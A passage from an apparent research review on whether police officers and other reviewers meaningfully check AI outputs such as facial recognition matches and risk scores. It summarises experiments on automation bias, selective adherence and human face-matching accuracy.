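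Even a careful check doesn't address the objection that the police should not be using the tool at all. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics in mixed groups to assess 13 uses of AI. All four groups that returned a verdict on scoring individuals' risk of offending called it unacceptable, and they objected to the idea itself rather than to how the police might carry it out. The three groups that rated live facial recognition would allow it in specific contexts with rigorous checks.

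Most participants came through a police programme on racial disparities, so they don't represent the public or the police as a whole. But the difference between the two verdicts is still informative. A promise that an officer will review each result may reassure people who worry about mistaken identity, but it doesn't address the objection to judging someone by a prediction.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automating a decision often leaves bias in place and also changes the decision itself, because automated decisions rely so heavily on what can be counted. For example, a risk score might include a teenager's three arrests but not the fact that an aunt has just taken the teenager in.

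Supporters could answer that this is why an officer has the last word. But a tool can curb an officer's prejudice only by changing what the officer does, and a prejudiced officer with the last word can reject the outputs that would have changed it. For the partnership to work, officers have to accept the tool's output when it is right and they are wrong, and override it when they are right and it is wrong. Freedom to override the tool allows them to do this but doesn't help them tell which situation they are in.

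### Following an accurate tool

An officer who almost always agrees with a good tool may be acting sensibly. In London, all but ten of the live facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were correct, so an officer who believed every one would have been right 99.5% of the time. If the software is better than the officer at comparing faces, overruling it may even do harm. Green also accepts that people may follow a tool that has proved trustworthy.

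This is a good reply, but it changes the case for the tool. If officers should believe alerts because the alerts are nearly always right, then the testing, the threshold and the quality of the watchlist protect the public. The police have to defend those, and they cannot also present the officer's agreement as a separate safeguard, because the officer has added nothing to the alert.

A system's accuracy in one place is a poor guide to its accuracy in another, because a larger share of alerts will be wrong where fewer wanted people pass the camera. An officer who trusts the system out of habit will keep relying on it even when the custody photograph is blurred or another force has paused the same software, while one who trusts it for a reason can notice that the reason no longer applies.

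How much checking is worthwhile depends on what the officer will do next. If the officer only plans to ask a passer-by for a name, a wrong alert delays that person by a few minutes, and a quick look at the two pictures may be enough. Before an arrest, even an error rate of one in 200 justifies a search for evidence that could clear the suspect.

### Two officers, one correct match

The dispute is about the difference between reliance and displacement. An officer relies on an AI output when it is one of the reasons for a decision the officer still makes, whereas the output displaces the officer's judgment when it alone determines the decision. The test is whether the officer would have acted differently had the output been wrong.

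Suppose two investigators receive the same facial recognition candidate for the same burglary, and he is the burglar. The first compares the faces closely, checks whether he was in custody that night, and finds that he sold the stolen laptop the next morning. The second glances at the photographs and approves the match. Both correctly identify him and send officers to arrest him, and both files record that an investigator confirmed the match.

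Now suppose the software had returned a lookalike who was in prison on the night of the burglary. The first investigator would have discovered this and dropped him as a suspect. The second would have sent officers to his address. The first investigator relied on the output, while the output replaced the second investigator's judgment, but the correct arrest doesn't reveal this difference. If the burglar's lawyer asked why the police had suspected their client, the first investigator could give reasons, and the second could say only that the system had matched him.

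In this question, "wrong" means wrong in a way that a reasonable check would have revealed. Some errors would fool anybody, such as mistaking an innocent identical twin with no alibi for the offender, and an investigator who missed one would not have given up any judgment. "Wrong" also covers more than mistaken identity. An alert can name the right person but be based on a warrant that a court has withdrawn, and a recommendation can follow from accurate data yet make no sense for the person concerned.

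A court might ask instead whether the decision would have been the same without the output. Green discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence after the judge, who had seen a computer-generated risk score, said that the sentence would have been the same without it. This test doesn't work well for face searches because it measures whether the output made a difference, not whether the officer exercised any judgment. Even the most careful use of a search would fail, because the first investigator would have had no suspect without the output. A detective who had made up his mind out of prejudice before seeing the match would pass.

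Nobody can rerun a real case with a wrong output, but a force can look at how officers respond across many cases. Counting how often they reject outputs is not enough. Imagine 100 matches, ten of them wrong, and three officers who each review them all:

| Officer | Wrong matches rejected | Right matches rejected | Wrong matches among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 2 of 90 (2%) |
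| Rejects ten at random | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The first two officers reject matches at the same rate, so a force could cite either as proof that its staff think for themselves, even though the matches the second officer accepts are no more reliable than the software's own. To tell the two officers apart, the force has to know which matches were wrong, either by following up cases afterwards or by adding known mistakes to the queue. The child welfare study came close to the second method, because the tool had given staff wrong scores during their ordinary work. London had only ten wrong alerts in a year, so most officers there would rarely or never see one, and a force could wait a long time before it could tell from its records whether anyone was checking.

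## Do police officers follow algorithmic advice in experiments?

In an experiment, researchers write the tool's advice themselves, so they can see how people respond to it without waiting for a real tool to make mistakes. In the few such experiments with police officers, the officers gave the advice some weight but did not simply obey it. In the most detailed one, they trusted advice more when it agreed with their intuition.

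### Students and pilots

The worry about automation bias grew out of flight simulator studies. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the computer, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who relied on the instruments alone outperformed those who had its help.

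*Automation*, a NASA report on this kind of experiment, found that having a computer aid caused people to miss events, but that they did slightly better than people without it when the aid made no error. A tool can therefore help in most cases and do harm in the few where it fails, which are the cases a human check is supposed to catch.

Professional pilots made such errors too. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so this doesn't prove that a sense of accountability prevents errors. The lack of effect from making pilots accountable does suggest that a policy declaring officers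 accountable may not be enough to make them check.

When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to remember signals that had not been there. Accountable judgment requires officers to give their reasons, and an officer who made the same error could sincerely describe evidence that never existed.

### Where to cut off a getaway

The most detailed test with police comes from the Netherlands. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), sent an online survey to about 400 officers through four local police departments. The survey had three scenarios, a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and 124 officers completed at least one, for a total of 294 responses.

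Each scenario included a map of two places where the officer could help cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place would seem natural. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect a fast car to head for the motorway, so a place near the motorway entrance fitted their professional intuition.

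The researchers decided at random whether the system recommended the intuitive place or the other one, and whether it gave a one-sentence reason, such as that robbers often flee by motorway. Officers chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 (none) to 7 (complete). The table gives the average trust in each group.

| Recommendation | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
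|---|---|---|
| Contradicted intuition | 4.73 (72 responses) | 4.98 (90 responses) |
| Fitted intuition | 5.26 (56 responses) | 5.25 (76 responses) |

Officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their intuition (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). Explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are less prone to automation bias than to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what they already think.

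The numbers support a milder version of that conclusion. Even advice that contradicted officers' intuition scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so officers were fairly willing to trust a system they had never used. The gap between the two kinds of advice was modest, about a third of a standard deviation.

Part of the gap may also be due to chance. Among officers who received no explanation, those given intuitive advice reported more trust in technology generally (5.60) than those given counterintuitive advice (5.03). Among officers who received explanations, the two groups had almost equal trust in technology, and the gap in their trust in the advice was only about half as large. Selten and colleagues doubt that the imbalance mattered much, and suggest that the advice may have changed how officers felt about technology.

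Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of choosing the recommended place. At that rate, a trust gap of 0.38 points would raise the share of officers who followed the advice only from about 57% to 59%. Officers may have followed intuitive advice much more often than this for reasons that the trust questions missed, but the article does not compare how often they followed each kind of advice.

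We can still estimate a minimum for how often officers followed counterintuitive advice, though. The published regression implies that officers followed the system in about 170 of the 294 responses. The advice was intuitive in 132 responses and designed to contradict intuition in the other 162. Even if officers followed all the intuitive advice, they must also have followed the counterintuitive advice about 38 times, or in nearly a quarter of those 162 responses.

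### What the Dutch experiment leaves open

In those 38 or so responses, the officer might have chosen the same place without any advice. The experiment included a group who saw the two places with no recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left it out of the analysis because it did not test any of their preregistered hypotheses. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how many decisions the system changed.

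The experiment also did not treat either place as the right answer. An officer who knows from experience that robbers take the motorway has good reason to doubt advice to go elsewhere. It is often sensible to trust a source more when it says something plausible. This becomes a bias when the officer's prior belief is wrong or held too confidently, and an experiment can detect that only if the researchers know which advice is correct.

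This limits the study's most reassuring claim, that officers can to some extent correct a faulty system because they don't follow it blindly. The officers put less trust in advice that surprised them, but the experiment didn't test whether they would also reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

The conditions were also much easier than police work. Officers answered at most three scenarios, with no queue of other calls and no suspect who would escape if they chose badly. They rated the scenarios as fairly realistic (5.24 out of 7). But Selten and colleagues point out that automation bias mainly occurs where people have worked with a reliable system for a long time. Three responses to an unfamiliar system cannot show whether officers would develop this habit over months of use.

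The finding on explanations will disappoint people who hope that officers will use AI more wisely if its advice comes with an explanation, but it is not conclusive. The confidence interval runs from a small loss of trust to a gain of 0.40 points, so explanations could affect trust as much as intuition did. Longer explanations, or explanations of how the whole system works, might also have a different effect.

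A useful explanation would make an officer trust good advice more and bad advice less, rather than increase trust in all advice. An explanation that robbers often use the motorway doesn't help an officer notice that these particular robbers have gone the other way. For that, the officer would need to know what information the system had used, such as a twenty-minute-old witness report. Selten and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and other research in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice.

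### A score for teachers

A larger set of experiments tested deference more directly, but on a task unrelated to policing. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked Dutch participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had three new teachers and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. They were told that the score was 95% accurate.

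The researchers made the scores and written evaluations disagree. The teacher with the lowest score always had a good or mixed evaluation, while a colleague with a higher score had a bad one. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human consultants had. Dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher counted as following the score.

| Participants | Date | Followed the algorithm | Followed the human experts |
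|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gives the same advice. About nine in ten participants overrode the score, whether it came from the algorithm or from human experts. Citizens treated the two much the same, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often.

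Under this demanding definition, someone who defers too much to algorithms and experts alike would not count as biased, although a police force should worry about both kinds of deference. The experiment also doesn't show that the participants judged well. If the score really was 95% accurate, some of them may have been wrong to ignore it.

The civil servants answered the survey weeks after the Dutch government resigned, in January 2021, over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk when it looked for fraud, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Antillean origin. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case in their answers. Among those who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the algorithm and the experts was too small to be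 statistically significant.

The results are pooled across civil servants from ministries, local government, defence and the police, so they provide only indirect evidence about police officers.

### When the low score belongs to a Moroccan name

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, following an output mainly when it fits what one already believes. In the second and third experiments, the teacher with the lowest score had a typical Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others, while all other information stayed the same. If prejudice affects how people use advice, more participants should follow the low score when it belongs to El Amrani. The researchers looked only at participants of Dutch descent.

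| Participants | Source of the score | Followed it against a Dutch name | Followed it against a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 citizens | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across the algorithm and human-expert groups combined, 12.3% of the citizens (47 of 383) followed the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 8.6% (35 of 409) followed it against the Dutch teacher. This is the main experimental evidence for selective adherence, and it is weak. The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers had planned because they predicted the direction. Almost all of the difference came from people who believed that human experts had produced the score. Among those who believed an algorithm had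 produced it, the gap was one percentage point.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected algorithms to worsen selective adherence, because a seemingly neutral score could make people feel free to act on a prejudice. The results did not support this, but the experiment was too small to show that algorithms reduce the problem.

The civil servants were less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination, though they accept that some may have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey from a panel linked to the government. Either way, the result suggests officials can avoid the pattern when they are thinking about it, but it is unknown how long this lasted.

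Research on American courts gives the idea more support. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. In laboratory experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, members of the public relied more on an algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that race also helps predict when courts depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice.

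### Why selective adherence threatens judgment

Selective adherence is harder to detect than blind obedience because the officer rejects some outputs. Suppose a tool flags 20 innocent people, ten from an estate that an officer associates with crime and ten from a wealthy suburb. The names from the suburb surprise the officer, who checks them carefully and clears eight. The names from the estate seem plausible, so the officer checks them quickly and clears two.

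The officer has halved the number of errors, and the force could truthfully say that human review works. But the tool had treated the two places equally, whereas eight of the ten people still under suspicion come from the estate, because the officer corrected the errors that were surprising and kept those that matched a prejudice.

Selten and colleagues conclude that even a system carefully freed from bias may fail to change an officer's biased decision, because its advice will go against the officer's intuition.

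If an officer would have ignored the software's advice had it contradicted their suspicion, advice that matches the suspicion does not test it. The decision can still look well founded on paper, because the file appears to contain two reasons, the officer's suspicion and the software's advice.

In *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (2026), researchers at the University of Queensland recommend training officers to question AI outputs regularly. Citing their own unpublished research, they say officers need to trust and mistrust the tools at the same time. This training would need to concentrate on the outputs that officers find convincing, because an officer with a prejudice already questions the others.

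### American officers and the rearrest score

Two American studies published in 2025 come closer to measuring what police do with advice, because participants made a forecast, saw the advice and could then revise their forecast. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 people, of whom about 300 had worked in law enforcement. Most of the rest were lawyers and paralegals.

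Participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw an estimate that came, supposedly, from an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of people like themselves. The researchers calculated the weight that each person gave to this advice as

weight = (size of the change in the forecast) ÷ (distance between the first forecast and the advice).

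A participant who first forecast 40%, saw advice of 60% and revised the forecast to 45% gave the advice a weight of 0.25. In 79% of cases, participants gave the advice a weight below 0.5, staying closer to their own first forecast than to the advice. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. But final forecasts were not significantly closer to the advice when it came from the algorithm than when it came from the judge. Participants from law enforcement responded much like the others.

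In a separate experiment, Kennedy and colleagues asked the same participants whether they would approve a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The only evidence identifying the suspect came from an anonymous informant, an eyewitness who had looked through police photographs, or a facial recognition program, and each identification was "75% sure". Participants found facial recognition and the eyewitness equally persuasive, and both slightly more persuasive than the informant.

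Matching an eyewitness is a low standard, since Kennedy and colleagues note that witnesses who look through police photographs feel pressure to pick someone. The scenario also makes a face search seem more informative than it is, because a real similarity score is not the percentage chance that a match is correct. Still, about 48% of all participants said they would probably approve the warrant based on a single uncorroborated identification.

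What participants said about algorithms did not reliably indicate how they used them. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but had changed every forecast to match the algorithm's. Others praised algorithms but gave the algorithm's advice little or no weight. This is another reason to be cautious about the Dutch study, whose main results concern the trust officers reported.

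The American and Dutch results seem to conflict, since most of the people on the imaginary school board overrode the score. The most likely explanation is that the board had a written evaluation that contradicted the score, whereas the Americans had only a few lines about a stranger. A detective who has interviewed the suspect is more like the board, and an arresting officer who has only a name is more like the Americans.

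A recent study of officials who knew their cases well fits this explanation. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of American caseworkers discussing real families. The caseworkers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they tended to say that it gave too much weight to the family's past or left out context, and they were unlikely to change their decision.

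The other American experiment tested whether an algorithm can correct a racial bias. In *Racial Implications of Police-Algorithm Interactions*, Lee (2025) showed police officers profiles of young offenders and asked them to predict each one's chance of rearrest within three years, before and after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Some officers saw the offender's race in every profile, some in none, and some in only part of them.

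Officers who could see race initially predicted higher rearrest rates for Black offenders than for white offenders with the same observable characteristics. Lee's short account of the results, *Can AI Help Reduce Human Bias?* (2025), reports no such gap when officers could not see race. Officers who knew the offender's race moved their predictions towards the algorithm's after seeing it. But only Black officers lowered their predictions significantly, while white officers made no significant change.

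This is the most direct evidence from police that an algorithm may fail to correct the judgments it is meant to improve, but the study needs repeating with more officers. Lee's preregistered plan, *Algorithmic Accuracy by Group and Recidivism Prediction* (2023), called for only 150 participants, each judging 20 profiles, and a sample of that size would probably include few Black officers. Finding a significant change in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the groups responded differently. The algorithm predicted arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, so agreeing with it would not make an officer's prediction fair.

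Hiding the offender's race narrowed the gap more than showing officers a score did. Race can be hidden when an officer is reading a file, but not when the officer is comparing faces or talking to a suspect.

These recent American studies rely on older data. Kennedy and colleagues ran their survey in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and Lee planned the fieldwork for early 2023. Many more officers have since used AI at work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that deference could grow as officials gain experience with systems that perform well, so these results may understate how readily officers would follow a tool now.

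A British experiment that was recruiting in 2026 may provide newer evidence. It is open to anyone who works or has worked in law enforcement or intelligence. Participants assess an ambiguous counter-terrorism case and explain their reasoning. The College of Policing says the researchers want at least 120 responses, or about 24 for each version of the survey. With groups of that size, the experiment could detect a large effect but would probably miss one as small as the Dutch officers' preference for advice that fitted their intuition.

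## How well can people check a face or fingerprint match?

Police rely on someone comparing two photographs to catch wrong matches early. Most people do this badly when they don't know the face, and seeing the machine's answer biases them towards it. Specialists do much better but still make many mistakes. Most of the face experiments tested passport staff or members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence about police.

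### Sixteen lookalikes

People are very good at matching faces they know, but an operator has usually never met the burglar or any of the candidates. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) report in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* that people matching strangers' faces make errors up to 20% of the time, even when both photographs are sharp, evenly lit and similarly posed. Stills from security cameras are often blurred or dark, or show only part of the face.

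The search makes the task harder still, because it picks out the people who look most like the suspect. The Police National Database holds about 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people only once in every million comparisons. A single search would then return, on average,

16,500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 16.5

innocent lookalikes. If the burglar is in the database, the operator has to find one right face among about 17. If not, every candidate is wrong, and the only correct answer is to reject them all.

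The rate of one in a million is invented but realistic. If the errors the National Physical Laboratory measured grow in proportion to database size, a search of 16.5 million images would return about a dozen wrong faces at a threshold of 0.75 and two or three at 0.80.

A close resemblance is weaker evidence when the police found the suspect by searching for one. A search of millions of faces would probably find somebody who looks like the burglar in the footage, whoever the burglar was. If a neighbour names a man and he turns out to look just like the burglar, the resemblance is stronger evidence, because an innocent man named in this way would be unlikely to look so similar.

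After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, FBI experts decided that a fingerprint on a bag of detonators belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody. The FBI withdrew the identification after examining another man's fingerprints, and apologised, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog.

Dror and Wertheim point out in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (2011) that the two prints were remarkably similar, and that the FBI could find such a close lookalike only because its computer searched tens of millions of prints. They argue that examiners need to adjust how much similarity they require when a print comes from so large a search. A more careful comparison might also have prevented the error. The inspector general found that the FBI's experts had overlooked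 "important differences" between the prints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006).

### Passport staff and a list of eight faces

Passport offices use the same kind of search as the police, to catch people who apply under a second name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested how well people check the results. For each of several hundred real Australian applicants, software picked the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport photographs. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that the applicant wasn't in the list.

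| Who checked the lists | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not there" without looking at the pictures would have scored 50%, more than the ordinary passport staff, but would never have caught a fraud. People did about as badly when the applicant was missing from the list as when the applicant was on it, so they must have picked out an innocent stranger from roughly half of the lists without the applicant.

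The passport staff checked about 60 lists a day and had an average of eight years' service, but those who had served longer were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%.

In an older experiment, people who compared a face with ten photographs got only about 30% wrong. White and colleagues give two reasons why people made more errors in their test. Their photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart, while those in the older test were taken minutes apart. Also, a computer chose the non-matching faces in their test from an enormous database, while people chose those in the older test from a small collection.

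These participants did slightly better with non-white faces (52.3%) than with white ones (48.1%), although research usually finds that people are worse at matching faces from other ethnic groups. The same effect may explain this, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had more white lookalikes to choose from.

An investigator can take longer than 18 seconds, which should help. But most crime footage is much worse than a passport photograph, and police lists can hold up to 50 faces. Other research found that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors with longer lists.

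An officer beside a camera van has to compare a photograph with a living person, which is also difficult. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them.

### When someone has already decided

In these tests nobody suggested an answer. Police usually know that the software has proposed a match, and an investigator also knows that an operator has agreed. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such knowledge affects people's judgments. They recruited 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and gave each 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or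 another person. The researchers assigned the labels so that only half were correct.

| Label | Different people, judged to be the same | Same person, judged to be the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A "same person" label could have this effect in two ways. It might distract people, so that they looked less carefully, or it might lead them to accept a weaker resemblance. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two:

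sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true pairs that people judge to be the same, F is the share of false pairs they judge to be the same, and z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity measures how well people tell true pairs from false ones. The criterion measures how much resemblance they require before answering "same".

People could tell the faces apart about equally well with either label. Sensitivity was 1.24 with "same person" labels and 1.38 with "different people" labels, a difference small enough to be chance. But the criterion fell from 0.27 to 0.05, meaning that people accepted less resemblance when they believed someone had already found a match. Asking an officer to look more carefully may not correct this.

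The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although the volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's identifications. In the British procedure, an investigator repeats the operator's comparison, but two checks catch far more errors than one only if they are independent. An investigator who knows that a trained colleague has confirmed the match starts with a "same person" label, and a lookalike that fooled the colleague is likely to fool the investigator too.

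The shift was modest, and people still did not accept most false pairs as matches. But the shift may be larger with worse images. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm swayed people more when the faces were masked, and burglars often cover their faces.

### The top of the fingerprint list

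Fingerprint examiners rarely identify the wrong person. In a 2011 study by the FBI and Noblis, a scientific non-profit, 0.1% of examiners' decisions were false positives, according to the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency. Dror and Wertheim tested whether the order of a computer's list of possible matches could still mislead examiners.

Researchers slipped test cases into the ordinary work of 23 fingerprint examiners, who didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, like those a crime scene might yield. Every mark came with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints, and the examiner had to compare the mark with every print on the list. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

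In 55,200 comparisons, the examiners made 49 false identifications. In 37 of these, the examiner reported two or more matches on one list, which cannot be right and may mean that they pressed the wrong button. The remaining 12 were 0.02% of all comparisons. But an examiner searching for a suspect goes through a whole list, and 12 errors in 3,680 lists is about one list in 300. The database held only about 3,000 people's prints, so it probably contained few close lookalikes, while a national database contains many more.

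The false identifications clustered in the first two places on the list, possibly because the computer had put the most similar prints there. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners made such errors even when the true match was further down, but similarity could still explain this, since a clear lookalike may be more convincing than a smudged true match. Their second experiment is better evidence that position itself influenced examiners. They shuffled some of the lists, and false identifications still came mostly from the top, although the analysis combined shuffled and unshuffled lists.

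Examiners also missed the true match about 27% of the time. Its position in the list made no difference overall, but when examiners compared prints quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that wasn't at the top. Examiners who take enough time can apparently overcome this effect.

### Scores and criminal records

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, looked for similar effects with faces. They showed 149 members of the American public a picture of a suspect from a real investigation and three candidates that a search had supposedly returned. All three were lookalikes the researchers had found online, so the right answer was "none of them".

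In one task, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to three candidate faces. People rated the face with the highest score as the most similar to the suspect, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.6 and 3.2 for the others. But the score didn't affect whom they picked, and each candidate received about a third of the identifications.

In the other task, the candidates came with random biographical details. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 43 chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 22 chose the man said to have been in prison during the robbery, and 19 chose the man said to have served in the US Coast Guard. In each task, most participants picked an innocent man, 74% in the one with scores and 57% in the one with biographies.

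Some participants seem not to have read closely, since 22 chose a man with a perfect alibi and most failed an attention test at the end. Someone doing this as a job would presumably take more care. The experiment also can't show that biographies mislead people more than scores do, because the faces were white in one task and Black in the other.

Still, the effect of a criminal record is a serious problem for police, because their databases consist largely of people they have arrested before. A detective may have good reason to consider a suspect's past convictions, but they are not evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. If knowing about the convictions makes the faces look more alike, the detective counts the convictions twice, once as background and again as part of a match that seems to be independent evidence.

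### Do a person and a machine together do better?

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested whether people and software correct each other's mistakes. Members of the British public judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with a computer's answer on the screen. The researchers told them exactly how accurate the computer was and asked them to correct it when it was wrong. The real software had made no mistakes on these pairs, so the researchers added some, mostly on the pairs it had found hardest.

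*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a similar result from a later experiment with Americans and a different set of faces.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, computer answers "same" or "different" (53 people) | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| 2022, computer also gives a similarity score (48 people) | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
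| 2024, computer answers "same" or "different" (160 people) | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

People were more accurate with the software's help, but on average they were still less accurate than the software alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its mistakes. In one of the 2022 experiments, Carragher and Hancock placed the software's errors on pairs that people working alone had judged correctly at least 89% of the time, and participants still often failed to correct them.

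People who trusted the software more improved more, which isn't surprising because anyone who copied every answer in the 2024 experiment would have scored 95%. But they would have caught none of the software's errors. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor test of a safeguard against wrongful arrest, since a force that judged its staff by it would reward them for not checking. A few participants did what the police hope for, accepting every correct answer and rejecting every wrong one.

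Combining people and software can work better when each judges separately. Carragher and Hancock cite research in which averaging their independent judgments was more accurate than relying on either the people or the algorithm alone. Independent judgment is hard to arrange in a police search because the operator sees only faces the software has already selected. The operator could at least compare the faces before seeing the software's scores.

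People tend to overlook mismatches when these are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that software assistance helped people detect such mismatches, though it could also bias their judgment. Wrong alerts from live facial recognition are also rare, but in those cases the software has already missed the mismatch, so an officer can't rely on it to catch the error.

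Participants in these experiments could only look at faces, whereas a detective can also make other enquiries. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) argues that critics who blame wrongful arrests on face recognition alone misunderstand a tool meant to support an ordinary investigation. That defence is fair when police carry out the investigation. It also means that protection against wrongful arrest comes mainly from corroborating evidence, and much less from a second look at the photographs.

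### Examiners and super-recognisers

Some people are much better at checking face matches than others. The specialist examiners in White's study scored 69% on the candidate lists, about 20 points more than everyone else. They missed the applicant about as often as the others, but were less likely to pick a stranger. In police work, this kind of improvement would protect innocent people without letting more offenders go.

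Super-recognisers do at least as well. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven of them scored 76% on the same kind of list, compared with 46% for students. When judging single pairs of photographs that also showed the body, they were right 97% of the time, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. *Super‐recognisers in Action* (Bobak, Hancock and Bate, 2015) reports that super-recognisers were also better at recognising faces from video, which is closer to police work.

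The groups were small, and even the super-recognisers got about a quarter of the lists wrong. Examiners might do better in a real case, where they can spend weeks on a comparison. Their advantage over other people is greatest when they have more time and good images, but many crime images are poor.

A force can get much of this benefit by having specialists check every candidate list. The investigator who looks next is probably worse at matching faces and already knows the specialist's answer. The investigator may still catch an occasional mistake, but may also reject a correct match. With live recognition, the officer in the street often has no specialist to ask.

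Training every investigator to the same standard would be difficult. Stewart and Kukucka describe the benefits of face-matching training as small and inconsistent, and many users receive no training. They cite a US government report that found that only 5% of FBI agents who used facial recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches. Experience helps only if people find out when they were wrong, and an investigator may never learn that a discarded candidate was the culprit.

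Investigators also can't rely on their own confidence. In the 2024 experiment, people who were more confident in their ability to match faces weren't significantly more accurate. White and colleagues recommend choosing staff by testing them on realistic candidate lists, which would be a cheap way to identify people who are good at the task. A force could also use the test to find out how many of the officers who now confirm its matches are no better than the public.

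## What do officers do with alerts and risk scores at work?

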